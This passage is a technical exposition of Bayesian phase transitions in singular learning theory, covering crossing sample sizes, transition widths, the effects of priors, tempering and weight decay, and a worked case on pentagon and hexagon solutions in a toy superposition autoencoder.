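The log odds of A are highest at $n = R$, which is 250 in this example, where they equal $\Delta\lambda(\log R - 1) + \Delta c$. With $\Delta\lambda = 1/4$, this maximum is only 1.15. In the earlier example, where $\Delta\lambda = 1$ and $R = 50$, the maximum is 2.9, which corresponds to a posterior share of 95% for A.

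At $n = R$, the two phases also have equal expected loss on a new sample, $L + \lambda/n$. Between $R$ and $n_c$, the posterior therefore favours the phase that predicts worse, as it did at 100 samples in the invented example. With equal constants, $n_c$ is $\log n_c$ times $R$. In the one-parameter example, the interval runs from 250 to 1,911 samples.

Because $\Delta\lambda$ is so small, the result is also sensitive to the constants. Changing A's loss to $0.001 + 16(w+1)^4$ keeps the minimum loss and the learning coefficient the same but halves the width of the valley, which subtracts $\log 2$ from the log odds of A. The crossing moves from 1,911 to 1,074, and A's largest share falls to 61%. An earlier crossing also appears at about 16 samples, so B leads at first, then A, then B again. An analyst who knew only the minimum losses and learning coefficients would miss the first crossing and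 misplace the second by about 800 samples.

### How wide the transition is

Near the crossing, the log odds of B against A rise almost linearly with $n$. Their slope is

$$s = -\Delta L - \frac{\Delta\lambda}{n_c},$$

which is also the difference between the two phases' expected losses on a new sample. B's share is then approximately $1/(1 + e^{-s(n - n_c)})$. A share of 10% corresponds to log odds of $-\log 9$ and a share of 90% to $\log 9$, so the change from one to the other takes about $2\log 9/s = 4.4/s$ samples. Dividing by $n_c$ and using the crossing equation gives the relative width:

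$$\frac{\text{width}}{n_c} \approx \frac{4.4}{\Delta\lambda(\log n_c - 1) + \Delta c}.$$

The difference in learning coefficients therefore has the most influence on how abrupt a transition looks. In the earlier example with $R = 50$, multiplying both $\Delta L$ and $\Delta\lambda$ by the same factor leaves the crossing at 282. The transition takes about 270 samples when $\Delta\lambda = 1$, 27 when $\Delta\lambda = 10$, and fewer than 3 when $\Delta\lambda = 100$. In the one-parameter example, the formula gives a width of about 5,000 samples, more than twice $n_c$. The linear approximation fails over a range this wide, but the conclusion that the change is gradual is still correct.

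An error of $\epsilon$ in the log odds moves the crossing by about $\epsilon/s$ samples, where $s$ is the slope of the log odds at the crossing. In the example with $R = 50$, an error of 1 in $\Delta c$ moves the crossing by 61 samples, and an error of 0.1 in $\Delta\lambda$ moves it by 34.

The switch can be called a jump only if its relative width is small. For a fixed model, each phase's occupancy is a smooth function of $n$, so there is no discontinuity. Physicists define a phase transition through a limit in which the system becomes infinitely large, but Watanabe points out that such a limit may not exist for layered networks with complex singularities. The relative width shrinks too slowly with the crossing's sample size to make the switch abrupt in practice. If $\Delta\lambda = 1$ and the constants are equal, a relative width of a tenth requires a crossing at about $3\times10^{19}$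 samples. An abrupt switch therefore requires a large difference in $\lambda$ or in the constants.

A workable convention is to call the switch a jump when its relative width is below a tenth, or equivalently when $\Delta\lambda(\log n_c - 1) + \Delta c$ exceeds 44. If the constants are equal ($\Delta c = 0$), $\Delta\lambda$ must be at least 7.4 for a crossing at a thousand samples and at least 3.4 for one at a million. Large networks could easily have differences of that size, but many toy models do not.

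*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) makes a related distinction by defining a crossover as a rapid but smooth change in which no quantity becomes nonanalytic in the large-system limit and no symmetry breaks. In its theory of linear attention, the attention pattern shifts from uniform pooling towards copying in a late stage of learning, and this stage is a crossover. It can still be sharp in a finite experiment and visibly lower the loss.

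Competition between two phases also affects the covariance between the losses on two data points. Lee and colleagues model the posterior near a crossing as a mixture of two distributions, one for each phase, and split this covariance into two parts. One part arises within the phases. The other arises because the phases have different average losses on those points, and it is proportional to $p_A p_B$, the product of the phases' posterior shares. This second part is therefore largest when the shares are equal, and it is most pronounced for the data points on which the phases' average losses differ most. Its peak is no narrower than the transition, and at shares of 10% and 90% it is still more than a third of its maximum.

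A histogram of the total loss $nL_n(w)$ over posterior samples is a more direct test. Within a phase, this total averages about $nL + \lambda$. At the crossing, the averages for A and B differ by $n_c s$, which equals $\Delta\lambda(\log n_c - 1) + \Delta c$, the denominator of the relative width. A sharp transition must therefore produce two well-separated peaks, at least 44 units apart under the convention above.

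*Quenched Ensemble Sampling* (2026) applies a test of this kind, borrowed from physics. In this test, two peaks with a valley between them indicate a phase transition, and a valley that deepens as the system grows indicates a first-order transition, the kind Lee and colleagues expect when two solutions compete. The valley deepened with dimension in a spike-and-slab test problem, but the neural network posteriors gave no evidence of a transition. The method blurs features narrower than a few units of total loss, so it could miss gradual transitions, whose peaks would be only a few units apart. The negative result is therefore evidence only against sharp transitions in the architectures and tasks tested.

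### How chance moves the crossing

The calculation so far leaves out the random difference, of order $\sqrt n$, between the total empirical losses of two solutions. Let $r_i$ be the log of the ratio between the probabilities that the best parameters of B and of A assign to sample $i$. Its mean is $-\Delta L$. Call its standard deviation $\sigma$. On a given data set, the log odds of B against A are

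$$\sum_{i=1}^n r_i - \Delta\lambda\log n - \Delta c,$$

plus the bounded random remainders that the working formula ignores. The sum has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt n$, which typically moves the crossing by about $\sigma\sqrt{n_c}/s$.

If B reproduces the true distribution and A comes close to it, $\sigma^2$ is approximately twice the loss difference. In the example with $R = 50$, the loss difference is 0.02, so $\sigma$ is 0.2. This fluctuation is too large for the linear estimate, so we solve the crossing equation again with $0.2\sqrt n$ added or subtracted. A data set one standard deviation in B's favour switches at about 130 samples, and one equally favourable to A switches at about 550, both far from the population value of 282.

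The posterior can also switch more than once for a single data set. If samples arrive one at a time, the log odds follow a random walk with a drift towards B, so they can change sign repeatedly near the crossing.

In the one-parameter example, the same rule gives a $\sigma$ of about 0.045 and a fluctuation of about 2 at the crossing. This fluctuation is larger than 1.15, the highest value A's log odds reach on a typical data set, so on real data A might lose its lead very early or keep it for thousands of samples longer than predicted.

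Raising $\Delta\lambda$ makes the crossing vary less between data sets, but it narrows the transition faster. With $\Delta\lambda = 10$ and a loss difference of 0.2, the crossing is still at 282 for a typical data set, and one standard deviation either way moves it to roughly 220 or 350. The transition takes only 27 samples. Each data set therefore shows a sharp switch, but the sample size at which it happens varies by more than the width of the switch. Averaging over data sets turns these sharp switches into a gradual curve. The occupancy curves of Chen and colleagues are averages of this kind, over ten data sets at each sample size. To see how abrupt a transition is, it is better to draw long sequences of data, sample the posterior for the first $n$ items of each at increasing $n$, and plot each sequence separately.

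The prediction is weakest when neither phase contains the true distribution. Two solutions can then have nearly the same loss but make quite different predictions, so $\sigma$ can be large while $\Delta L$ is small. The relatively finite variance condition does not rule this out, because Chen and colleagues impose it within each phase, so it does not limit the difference between phases. The accumulated loss difference exceeds one standard deviation of the noise only when $n > \sigma^2/(\Delta L)^2$. For a loss difference of 0.02, that is 100 samples if $\sigma = 0.2$ and 2,500 if $\sigma = 1$. In the second case, a predicted crossing at 282 would be of little use, because which phase led would depend on chance. An analyst can estimate $\sigma$ by evaluating both solutions on the same held-out samples and taking the standard deviation of the differences in loss.

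### Several transitions in a row

With three or more phases, the free energies of two phases can cross without changing which phase the posterior prefers. We can add a third phase C with $\lambda = 3$ to the earlier example and consider two possible values for its loss.

| Loss of C | A and B cross at | B and C cross at | A and C cross at | Leading phases as $n$ grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 282 | 647 | 399 | A, B, C |
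| 0.25 | 282 | 171 | 215 | A, C |

In the first row, the crossings at 282 and 647 are global transitions. The crossing of A and C at 399 is only local, because B has about 79% of the mass then. In the second row, C overtakes A before B does, and B never leads. When B overtakes A, at 282 samples, each has about 5% of the mass. Someone who solved the equation only for A and B would predict this crossing correctly but wrongly conclude that the posterior moves to B.

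A diagram shows which phases ever lead. Plot each phase as a point, with $\lambda$ on the horizontal axis and $L$ on the vertical axis. If the constants are equal, the leading phase at sample size $n$ is the one that minimises

$$L + t\lambda, \qquad t = \frac{\log n}{n}.$$

Points with the same value of $L + t\lambda$ lie on a line with slope $-t$. The leading phase is the first point that such a line touches as it moves up from below all the points. As $n$ grows beyond $e$, $t$ shrinks towards zero and the line flattens, so the point of contact moves right, towards higher coefficients and lower losses. The leading phases are therefore corners on the lower edge of the convex hull of the points. Since $t$ is never greater than $1/e$, a segment of this edge that falls more steeply than that produces no switch, so a switch requires $R > e$, as before.

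For $L_C = 0.27$, the slopes from A to B and from B to C are $-0.02$ and $-0.01$, so the path flattens and B is a corner. For $L_C = 0.25$, the slopes are $-0.02$ and $-0.03$, so the path steepens and B lies above the straight line from A to C.

Chen and colleagues derive the same rule from a pair of crossings. Suppose A gives way to B at $n_1$ and B gives way to C at a larger $n_2$, with equal constants. Because $n/\log n$ increases over the relevant range,

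$$-\frac{\Delta\lambda_1}{\Delta L_1} < -\frac{\Delta\lambda_2}{\Delta L_2}, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \frac{\Delta L_1}{\Delta\lambda_1} < \frac{\Delta L_2}{\Delta\lambda_2}.$$

The slopes are negative and become less so with each transition, so the path through the $(\lambda, L)$ plane is convex. Each transition must reduce the loss by less per unit of added complexity than the one before it.

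The rule gives a quick check on a proposed sequence of Bayesian transitions, including one inferred from a training run. If the path departs from convexity by more than the errors in $\lambda$ can explain, either the crossings do not occur in the proposed order or the constants differ. Chen and colleagues find that the training transitions they observed in the toy autoencoder follow convex paths, though one bend is slight and several of the coefficients are estimates. Passing the check is only weak evidence for a Bayesian explanation, because any training run whose loss falls in shrinking steps while the coefficient rises in roughly equal steps traces a convex path, whatever the cause.

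The rule can fail when the phases' constants differ, because the leading phase then minimises $L + t\lambda + c/n$. In the second row of the table, B comes closest to leading at 215 samples, where its free energy is about 1.1 above that of A and C. If B's constant were lower than theirs by slightly more than this gap, B would lead for a short range of sample sizes even though it lies above the line.

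## How the prior and the temperature change which phase wins

The local free energy of each phase depends on the prior and the temperature as well as the sample size. Changing the prior or the temperature can therefore move the posterior from one phase to another while the data stay the same.

### Priors that only move the crossing

Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, proves that a solution has the same learning coefficient and multiplicity under every smooth prior that is positive there. Near the solution, such a prior lies between two positive constants, so replacing it with a uniform prior changes the phase's marginal likelihood by at most a constant factor. This affects only the constant $c$.

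In the example with $R = 50$ and $\Delta\lambda = 1$, the crossing is at 282 samples. A prior that is twice as dense at A as at B adds $\log 2$ to $\Delta c$ and moves the crossing to 324. If the prior is ten times as dense at A as at B, the crossing moves to 417. A prior more than 18 times as dense at B as at A removes the crossing, and A never leads.

The width of a Gaussian prior also matters. Suppose the best parameters of a phase form a flat subspace, with the same curvature all along it, and let $w^*$ be the point of that subspace closest to the origin. If the prior has standard deviation $\tau$ in every direction, the formula for a minimally singular solution gives

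$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda\log(n\tau^2) + \frac{\|w^*\|^2}{2\tau^2} + \frac12\log\det H_\perp.$$

Doubling $\tau$ raises the complexity term as much as quadrupling the sample size would, but does not change the fit term. In the same example, this moves the crossing from 282 to 364 if the phases' norms are similar. Narrowing the prior favours the more complex phase, but if that phase also has the larger norm, the third term eventually outweighs the gain. The two effects balance at $\tau^2 = \Delta\|w^*\|^2/(2\Delta\lambda)$, and both occur in the polygon solutions of the toy autoencoder.

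### Priors that change the learning coefficient

A prior that is zero or infinite at a solution can change $\lambda$ itself. A simple example uses the loss $a^2b^2$ on the square $[-1,1]^2$, which is zero on the two lines $a=0$ and $b=0$. For the one-unit network $a\tanh(bx)$ learning the zero function, the outgoing weight $a$ is zero on the first line and the incoming weight $b$ is zero on the second.

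Let the prior density be constant in $b$ and proportional to $|a|^{s-1}$ in $a$, with $s>0$. It is uniform when $s=1$, infinite along $a=0$ when $s<1$, and zero there when $s>1$.

The learning coefficient is still the smallest value of $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$, but in the definition that Watanabe (2022) gives in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, the exponents $h_j$ include any powers that the prior contributes. Here the loss is already a product of powers, with $k=1$ for both parameters, and the prior contributes $h=s-1$ for $a$ and $h=0$ for $b$. Hence

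$$\lambda = \min\left(\frac s2, \frac12\right),$$

with multiplicity 2 at $s=1$ and 1 otherwise.

These values reflect how much prior mass lies near each line. At a typical value of $b$, the loss is within $1/n$ of zero if $|a|$ is below about $n^{-1/2}$, and this strip has prior mass of order $n^{-s/2}$. The corresponding strip around $b=0$ has mass of order $n^{-1/2}$, so the line $a=0$ dominates when $s<1$ and the line $b=0$ dominates when $s>1$. We can calculate occupancies by dividing the square along its diagonals and integrating $e^{-na^2b^2}$ against the prior on each side.

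| $s$ | $\lambda$ | Share with $\lvert a\rvert<\lvert b\rvert$, $n=1{,}000$ | Same share, $n=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 91% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 79% | 90% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 11% | 2% |

The posterior thus moves from one line to the other as $s$ passes 1, but the change is gradual even at a million samples. The separation is slow because the two phases meet at the origin, where the near-optimal set is widest. For large $n$, the odds in favor of the preferred phase grow only like $n^{|s-1|/4}$.

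Both lines have the same loss and represent the same function, so a plot of test loss against $s$ would not show which line holds the mass. More data only strengthens the preference that the prior created.

With Jeffreys' prior, the statistical model fixes the exponents. For the one-unit network, the prior is proportional to $|a||b|^3$ near the origin. The two values become $(1+1)/2=1$ and $(3+1)/2=2$, so $\lambda=1=d/2$. Watanabe (2000) proves in *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities* that Jeffreys' prior gives $\lambda=d/2$ and $m=1$ for any network with one hidden layer that can represent the true function.

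### Mixtures with too many components

A mixture model describes data as coming from several component distributions, whose weights add up to 1. If the model has more components than the true distribution, it can represent the truth in two ways. A spare component can have zero weight, which leaves its other parameters free, or it can duplicate a real component and share its weight. These options correspond to the lines $a=0$ and $b=0$.

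The usual prior on the weights $p_1,\dots,p_k$ is a Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to $\prod_j p_j^{\alpha_j-1}$. The analyst chooses the hyperparameters $\alpha_j$. When they all equal $\alpha$, this common value plays the role of $s$.

Suppose each component has $d$ parameters of its own and the model has one spare component. If the spare component's parameters are free, its weight must be below about $n^{-1/2}$ to barely affect the fit, which adds $\frac\alpha2\log n$ to the free energy. If it instead duplicates a real component, the two can move apart by a small distance $\delta$ while their weighted average stays fixed. The first-order effects then cancel, so the density changes by order $\delta^2$ and the loss by order $\delta^4$. The distance can therefore be as large as $n^{-1/4}$ in each of $d$ directions, which adds $\frac d4\log n$ to the free energy. The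 two increases are equal at $\alpha=d/2$.

Rousseau and Mengersen (2011), in *Asymptotic behaviour of the posterior distribution in overfitted mixture models*, prove this threshold for the true posterior under regularity conditions. If every $\alpha_j$ is below $d/2$, the posterior concentrates on parameters whose spare components have a total weight below $n^{-1/2+\epsilon}$, for any $\epsilon>0$. If every $\alpha_j$ is above $d/2$, two or more components merge and keep non-negligible weights. The theorem doesn't cover cases where some $\alpha_j$ equals $d/2$ or where the $\alpha_j$ fall on both sides of it. Rousseau and Mengersen conjecture that the posterior has no stable limit when every $\alpha_j$ equals $d/2$.

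They also fitted two-component normal mixtures to samples from a single normal distribution. With $d=1$ and $\alpha=1$, which is above the threshold, both component means approached the true mean, but the weights were unstable. With $d=2$ and $\alpha=1$, which is exactly at the threshold, the outcome varied between data sets. With more parameters per component, one component was effectively empty.

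For multinomial mixtures, which model counts in $L$ categories, the learning coefficient is known exactly. Watanabe and Watanabe (2022), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Generalization Error in Multinomial Mixtures*, consider a two-component model when the truth is a single multinomial distribution with no category of probability zero. They find

$$\lambda = \frac{L-1}{2}+\min\left(\frac\alpha2,\frac{L-1}{4}\right),$$

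with multiplicity 2 at $\alpha=(L-1)/2$. Since each component has $L-1$ free parameters, this is the same threshold, $d/2$. With three categories, the uniform prior on the weights ($\alpha=1$) lies exactly on it.

The threshold is different in variational Bayes, a common approximation that replaces the posterior with the closest distribution in a simpler family. For mixtures, the parameters in this family are usually independent of the labels that assign data points to components. In *Stochastic Complexities of Gaussian Mixtures in Variational Bayesian Approximation*, Watanabe and Watanabe (2006) prove upper and lower bounds on the variational free energy for normal mixtures in $M$ dimensions whose only component parameters are the means. Both bounds change form at $\alpha=(M+1)/2$.

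An empty component adds $\alpha\log n$ to the upper bound, and a used one adds $\frac{M+1}{2}\log n$, which is half a $\log n$ for each of its parameters, as in a regular model. The approximation therefore loses the smaller penalty that duplicated components have in the true posterior. The upper bound matched their experiments with $\alpha=1$ in 1 and 10 dimensions, but they did not prove it is exact.

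| Source | Posterior | Component parameters | Threshold for $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rousseau and Mengersen | True | $d$ | $d/2$ |
| Watanabe and Watanabe (2022) | True | $L-1$ | $(L-1)/2$ |
| Watanabe and Watanabe (2006) | Variational | $M$ | $(M+1)/2$ |

In every row, spare components empty below the threshold and stay in use above it. When $\alpha$ is between $M/2$ and $(M+1)/2$, the true and variational posteriors behave differently. For example, with two-dimensional data and $\alpha=1.2$, the theory predicts that the true posterior uses a spare component to duplicate another, while the variational posterior empties it. An analyst who used variational Bayes to test the true posterior's threshold would find the switch at $(M+1)/2$ instead of $M/2$.

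These are also limits for large $n$. Ignoring constants, the odds of duplicating rather than emptying one spare component scale as $n^{\alpha/2-d/4}$. To raise the probability of duplication from 10% to 90%, $\alpha$ must therefore increase by about 1.3 at a thousand samples and about 0.6 at a million. A fit close to the threshold may show either pattern or a mixture of both.

### Tempered posteriors

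A tempered posterior multiplies the log likelihood by an inverse temperature $\beta$:

$$p_\beta(w\mid D_n)\propto e^{-n\beta L_n(w)}\varphi(w).$$

The ordinary posterior has $\beta=1$. As $\beta$ falls to zero, the distribution approaches the prior, and as $\beta$ grows, it concentrates on the parameters with the lowest empirical loss. In regression with Gaussian noise, setting $\beta=1/2$ is equivalent to doubling the assumed noise variance.

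Since $n\beta$ now multiplies the loss where $n$ did before, the volume argument behind the working formula applies with $n\beta$ in place of $n$. Minus the logarithm of a phase's integral is approximately

$$n\beta L + \lambda\log(n\beta) + c.$$

The crossing condition becomes

$$n\beta\,\Delta L + \Delta\lambda\log(n\beta)+\Delta c = 0.$$

If the ordinary posterior switches from phase A to phase B at $n_c$ samples, the tempered posterior on $n$ samples switches at $\beta_c=n_c/n$. In the example where $n_c=282$, the tempered posterior on 1,000 samples favours A below about $\beta=0.28$ and B above it.

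Watanabe writes the complexity term with $\log n$ instead of $\log(n\beta)$, because $\log\beta$ is a constant if $\beta$ stays fixed as $n$ grows. That version doesn't work for locating a transition in temperature, and in this example it would put the switch at $\beta=0.35$.

The difference also matters when $\beta$ depends on $n$. WBIC, Watanabe's estimator of the free energy, averages the total loss over a posterior with $\beta=1/\log n$. In the example, this tempered posterior favours A until about 2,170 samples, while the ordinary posterior switches to B at 282.

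Tempering $n$ samples is not the same as using only $n\beta$ of them, even though the working formula gives the same odds. With $r_i$ again the log ratio of the probabilities that B and A assign to sample $i$, the tempered log odds of B against A are

$$\beta\sum_{i=1}^n r_i-\Delta\lambda\log(n\beta)-\Delta c.$$

The random part has standard deviation $\beta\sigma\sqrt n$. With $n\beta$ samples and no tempering it would be $\sigma\sqrt{n\beta}$, which is larger by a factor of $1/\sqrt\beta$. The random remainders within each phase shrink by the same factor. The next table gives the crossings for data sets one standard deviation in favour of B and of A, when $\sigma=0.2$.

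| Method | Crossing in $n\beta$, data favour B | Crossing in $n\beta$, data favour A |
|---|---|---|
| Add samples, $\beta=1$ | 130 | 550 |
| Temper 1,000 samples | 202 | 446 |
| Temper 100,000 samples | 272 | 293 |

Tempering a large data set therefore gives a better estimate of the population crossing, 282, than a single small data set does. It also removes the repeated switching that can happen as samples arrive one at a time, because the sum of the $r_i$ is fixed for a given data set and the log odds are a smooth function of $\beta$. But a temperature sweep cannot show how much the crossing varies between small data sets. Measuring that variation requires drawing new data.

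The predictions differ as well. Watanabe's formula for the average excess loss of the tempered posterior's prediction, within one phase, is

$$\frac1n\left(\frac{\lambda-\nu}{\beta}+\nu\right),$$

to leading order. The quantity $\nu$, called the singular fluctuation, comes from the posterior variance of the log likelihood. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, $\nu=\lambda=d/2$, so the excess loss is $d/(2n)$ at every fixed $\beta$. A posterior on only $n\beta$ samples would have an excess loss of $d/(2n\beta)$, or 3.5 times as much at $\beta=0.28$. A change of phase under tempering can therefore match one at a smaller sample size without reproducing its test loss.

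### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights to the training objective, which becomes $L_n(w)+\frac\gamma2\|w\|^2$. Practitioners often describe this penalty as a Gaussian prior. To compare the two, multiply the objective by $n$. The penalty becomes $\frac{n\gamma}2\|w\|^2$, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior with variance

$$\tau^2=\frac1{n\gamma}.$$

A fixed prior therefore requires $\gamma$ to fall in proportion to $1/n$. If $\gamma$ stays at $10^{-4}$ instead, the corresponding prior has a standard deviation of 3.2 at a thousand samples and 0.1 at a million. Its log density at a given nonzero $w$ grows in proportion to $n$, just as the log likelihood does, so no constant $c$ can represent it. The analyst has to include it in the loss,

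$$L_\gamma(w)=L(w)+\frac\gamma2\|w\|^2,$$

and then find the minimum and the learning coefficient of each phase again. Both can change. The loss $a^2b^2$ has $\lambda=1/2$, but $a^2b^2+\frac\gamma2(a^2+b^2)$ has an isolated quadratic minimum at the origin, with $\lambda=1$. The penalty has removed the two flat valleys.

A prior that narrows more slowly gives an intermediate case. *Asymptotic Analysis of the Bayesian Likelihood Ratio for Testing Homogeneity in Normal Mixture Models* (2018) treats a normal mixture with an excess loss of $\frac12a^2b^2$. If the prior confines one parameter to an interval whose width shrinks like $n^{-\kappa}$, with $0<\kappa<\frac12$, the coefficient of $\log n$ falls from $\frac12$ to $\frac12-\kappa$. This is because rescaling that parameter to a fixed interval changes the effective sample size from $n$ to $n^{1-2\kappa}$.

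When $\gamma$ doesn't depend on $n$, varying it can produce a transition through the loss alone. Take a linear network with one hidden unit, $f(x)=abx$, and the penalised loss $\frac12(1-ab)^2+\frac\gamma2(a^2+b^2)$. For $\gamma<1$, the best parameters satisfy $ab=1-\gamma$. For $\gamma\ge1$, the best choice is $a=b=0$. The optimum moves continuously to zero as $\gamma$ rises to 1. At $\gamma=1$, the loss is

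$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12(a-b)^2+\tfrac12a^2b^2,$$

which is quartic along the line $a=b$, so the learning coefficient dips from 1 to 3/4 at that one value of $\gamma$.

A second hidden layer makes the change abrupt. With $f(x)=abcx$ and the same kind of penalty, the origin is a local minimum for every positive $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ rises past 0.397, the penalised loss at the origin falls below that of the nonzero solution, and the optimal product $abc$ jumps from 1/2 to 0. Both minima are quadratic in all three parameters, so each has $\lambda=3/2$ and the $\log n$ terms cancel. The phase with the lower penalised loss therefore wins, and in the limit of large $n$ the switch stays at the same $\gamma$.

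Liu Ziyin and Masahito Ueda derived the same contrast in 2022. They found a continuous transition for networks with one hidden layer and a discontinuous one for deeper networks. In 2023, Chen and colleagues kept the prior fixed and varied the sample size, so their transitions depend on differences in the learning coefficient $\lambda$, which play no part in the example with two hidden layers. A jump that appears as weight decay varies is therefore evidence for the singular model selection principle only if the learning coefficients of the two phases differ enough to affect where the jump happens.

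## Worked case of polygon solutions in the toy model of superposition

The toy autoencoder of Chen and colleagues simplifies a model that researchers built to study superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Its small size makes the first four steps of the analysis feasible, from choosing the phases to sampling the posterior. Its loss has a closed formula, and the coefficients of its two leading solutions can be found by counting dimensions.

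### The network and its loss

The network computes

$$f(x,w)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^TWx+b).$$

The column $W_i$ of the two-by-six matrix $W$ is the vector for input $i$, and $b$ contains the biases. Multiplying by $W$ compresses the six inputs into two numbers, and multiplying by $W^T$ expands them back to six.

Only one input is active at a time. To draw a sample, pick one of the six inputs at random, give it a value $\mu$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and set the others to zero. If input $i$ is active, output $j$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu\,W_i\cdot W_j+b_j)$. The ideal network would return $\mu$ at output $i$ and zero everywhere else. Chen and colleagues measure the error by

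$$L(w)=\mathbb E\,\|x-f(x,w)\|^2.$$

Two vectors less than 90 degrees apart interfere, because activating one input also raises the output of the other. A negative bias suppresses this interference, but it also weakens the correct output, so the vectors have to be longer.

At most four vectors fit in a plane with at least 90 degrees between neighbours. A network can therefore reproduce four inputs perfectly and ignore the other two. When an ignored input is active, the squared error is $\mu^2$. The average of $\mu^2$ is $1/3$, and each input is active a sixth of the time, so each ignored input adds $1/18\approx0.0556$ to the loss.

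### The polygon solutions

Chen and colleagues call a solution a $k$-gon if $k$ of the vectors have equal length and point to the corners of a regular polygon. In the standard form, the remaining vectors are zero and their biases are negative. Chen and colleagues prove that these $k$-gons are critical points of the loss and list 18 families for six inputs, mostly variants of the square.

| Solution | Vector length | Bias of used inputs | Unused inputs | Loss | $\lambda$ | Prior term |
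|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 0 | Two, with negative biases | 0.1111 | About 5.3 (estimate) | 2.00 |
| Pentagon | 1.170 | −0.282 | One, with a negative bias | 0.0687 | 7 | 3.62 |
| $5^+$-gon | 1.170 | −0.282 | One, with bias 1/12 | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 3.63 |
| Hexagon | 1.321 | −0.618 | None | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 6.38 |

The prior term is half the squared norm of the parameters, with any unused negative bias set close to zero.

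In the pentagon, neighbouring vectors have a dot product of 0.423. With a bias of −0.282, an active input triggers its neighbours' outputs only when $\mu$ is above 0.67. The errors on the five represented inputs add up to 0.013, and the unrepresented input accounts for the other 0.056 of the loss. The hexagon represents all six inputs, but its vectors are closer together, and its errors add up to 0.048. Representing the sixth input therefore lowers the total loss by only 0.021.

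The sixth input also has no effect on the output of the $5^+$-gon, but a bias of $1/12$ makes the sixth output a constant $1/12$. This is the best constant because it equals the input's average value, $\frac16\times\frac12=\frac1{12}$. It lowers the loss by $(1/12)^2\approx0.0069$.

The hexagon has the lowest loss in the catalogue, which Chen and colleagues do not claim is complete. In a follow-up project with binary inputs, Neubauer and Assis found a better hexagon, with vectors of length $\sqrt2$ and biases of −1. They quote Zhongtian Chen's explanation that the original team left it out because the loss is not analytic there. This hexagon reproduces the active input perfectly when that input always equals 1. When $\mu$ is uniform between 0 and 1, as in the original model, its loss is $1/12\approx0.083$, and raising the biases would lower it. It is therefore not a critical point of the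 original model and does not compete with the pentagon there.

### Counting the dimensions

The earlier count, which gave 7 for the pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon, works for any standard polygon with five to eight corners. Three constrained parameters for each used input, less one for rotation, give

$$\lambda=\frac{3k-1}{2}.$$

Chen and colleagues prove that the count is valid here. Near the pentagon, the loss depends only on the parameters of the five used inputs, and the Hessian in those parameters is non-degenerate apart from the rotational symmetry.

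The formula does not cover the $5^+$-gon, whose coefficient is 8.5 because the loss also constrains its unused input.

This count doesn't work for the square, because the second derivatives of the loss at that solution depend on the direction of approach. Chen and colleagues instead estimate the square's coefficient by sampling, at about 5.3. The same method gives 7.7 for the pentagon and 9.0 for the hexagon, which are too high by 0.7 and 0.5. The estimate for the square may also be off, so predictions that involve it are less certain.

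Adding inputs to the network changes a $k$-gon's loss but not its coefficient. With eight inputs, the formulas of Chen and colleagues give a loss of 0.1145 for a heptagon that represents seven of them and 0.1155 for an octagon that represents all eight. The heptagon also has the lower coefficient and the smaller prior term, so the working formula predicts no switch from heptagon to octagon at any sample size.

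### Predicting the switch

The comparison of pentagon and hexagon uses three differences:

$$\Delta L=0.04819-0.06874=-0.02055,\qquad \Delta\lambda=8.5-7=1.5,$$
$$\Delta c=6.37767-3.62417=2.7535.$$

The crossing equation becomes

$$n=\frac{1.5}{0.02055}\left(\log n+\frac{2.7535}{1.5}\right)=73.0\,(\log n+1.836),$$

and repeated substitution gives $n_c=601$.

The transition is gradual. Near the crossing, the log odds change by 0.018 per sample, so the hexagon's share rises from 10% to 90% over about 240 samples. Solving directly puts the 10% share at 477 samples and the 90% share at 721. The relative width of the transition is 0.40, four times the limit for calling it a jump.

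Changing the standard deviation $\tau$ of the Gaussian prior divides the prior term by $\tau^2$:

| Prior standard deviation | $\Delta c$ | Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.01 | 1,043 |
| 1 | 2.75 | 601 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 485 |
| Very large | 0 | 445 |

A narrow prior delays the hexagon because the hexagon has larger vectors and biases. These figures include only the difference in norm. A wider prior also has a lower density near the origin, which penalizes the hexagon slightly more because the pentagon's unused bias can lie anywhere below zero. For wide priors, this adds roughly $\log\tau$ to $\Delta c$. At $\tau=10$, including this term moves the crossing from 447 to about 578, so the crossing does not converge to 445 as $\tau$ grows.

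### What the samples show

To test the prediction, Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior with the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a Markov chain method that uses gradients to make long moves. The prior was a standard Gaussian. At each sample size they generated ten data sets, and for each data set they ran six chains from random starting points. Each chain ran for 5,000 iterations after a burn-in of 500. They kept one iteration in ten, which gave 3,000 posterior samples per data set.

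They then sorted the samples into phases by the number of corners and the number of positive biases. Averaged over the ten data sets, the pentagon was the most common phase until the sample size reached between 600 and 700, and the hexagon was the most common after that.

A sample can have five corners without resembling the pentagon solution, so they checked the labels with t-SNE, which places similar points close together on a two-dimensional map. They treated samples as identical if they differed only by a rotation or a relabelling of the inputs. They inspected clusters at dataset sizes of 500, 700 and 1,000 and confirmed which phase was the largest. At dataset sizes below about 400, more samples lie far from any known solution and high-loss variants of the square become common, so the measured share of each phase is unreliable.

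Two smaller versions of the model served as further tests. With four inputs, the square has zero loss and no triangle does, so the theory predicts that the square always leads, and it did in the samples. With five inputs, the theory predicts a switch from square to pentagon, and the samples show one. The theory locates this switch less precisely, because the square's coefficient could be anything from 4 to 5.5, depending on the direction of approach. The crossing could therefore fall anywhere from a sample size of about 190 to one of about 380.

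Chance also strongly affects when the crossing occurs with six inputs. Under the printed loss, the difference in loss between the hexagon and a pentagon that ignores a given input has a standard deviation of 0.17 per sample, or about 4 units of log odds over 600 samples. The crossing would occur at about 400 samples if the data favoured the hexagon by one standard deviation, and at about 880 if they favoured that pentagon by the same amount.

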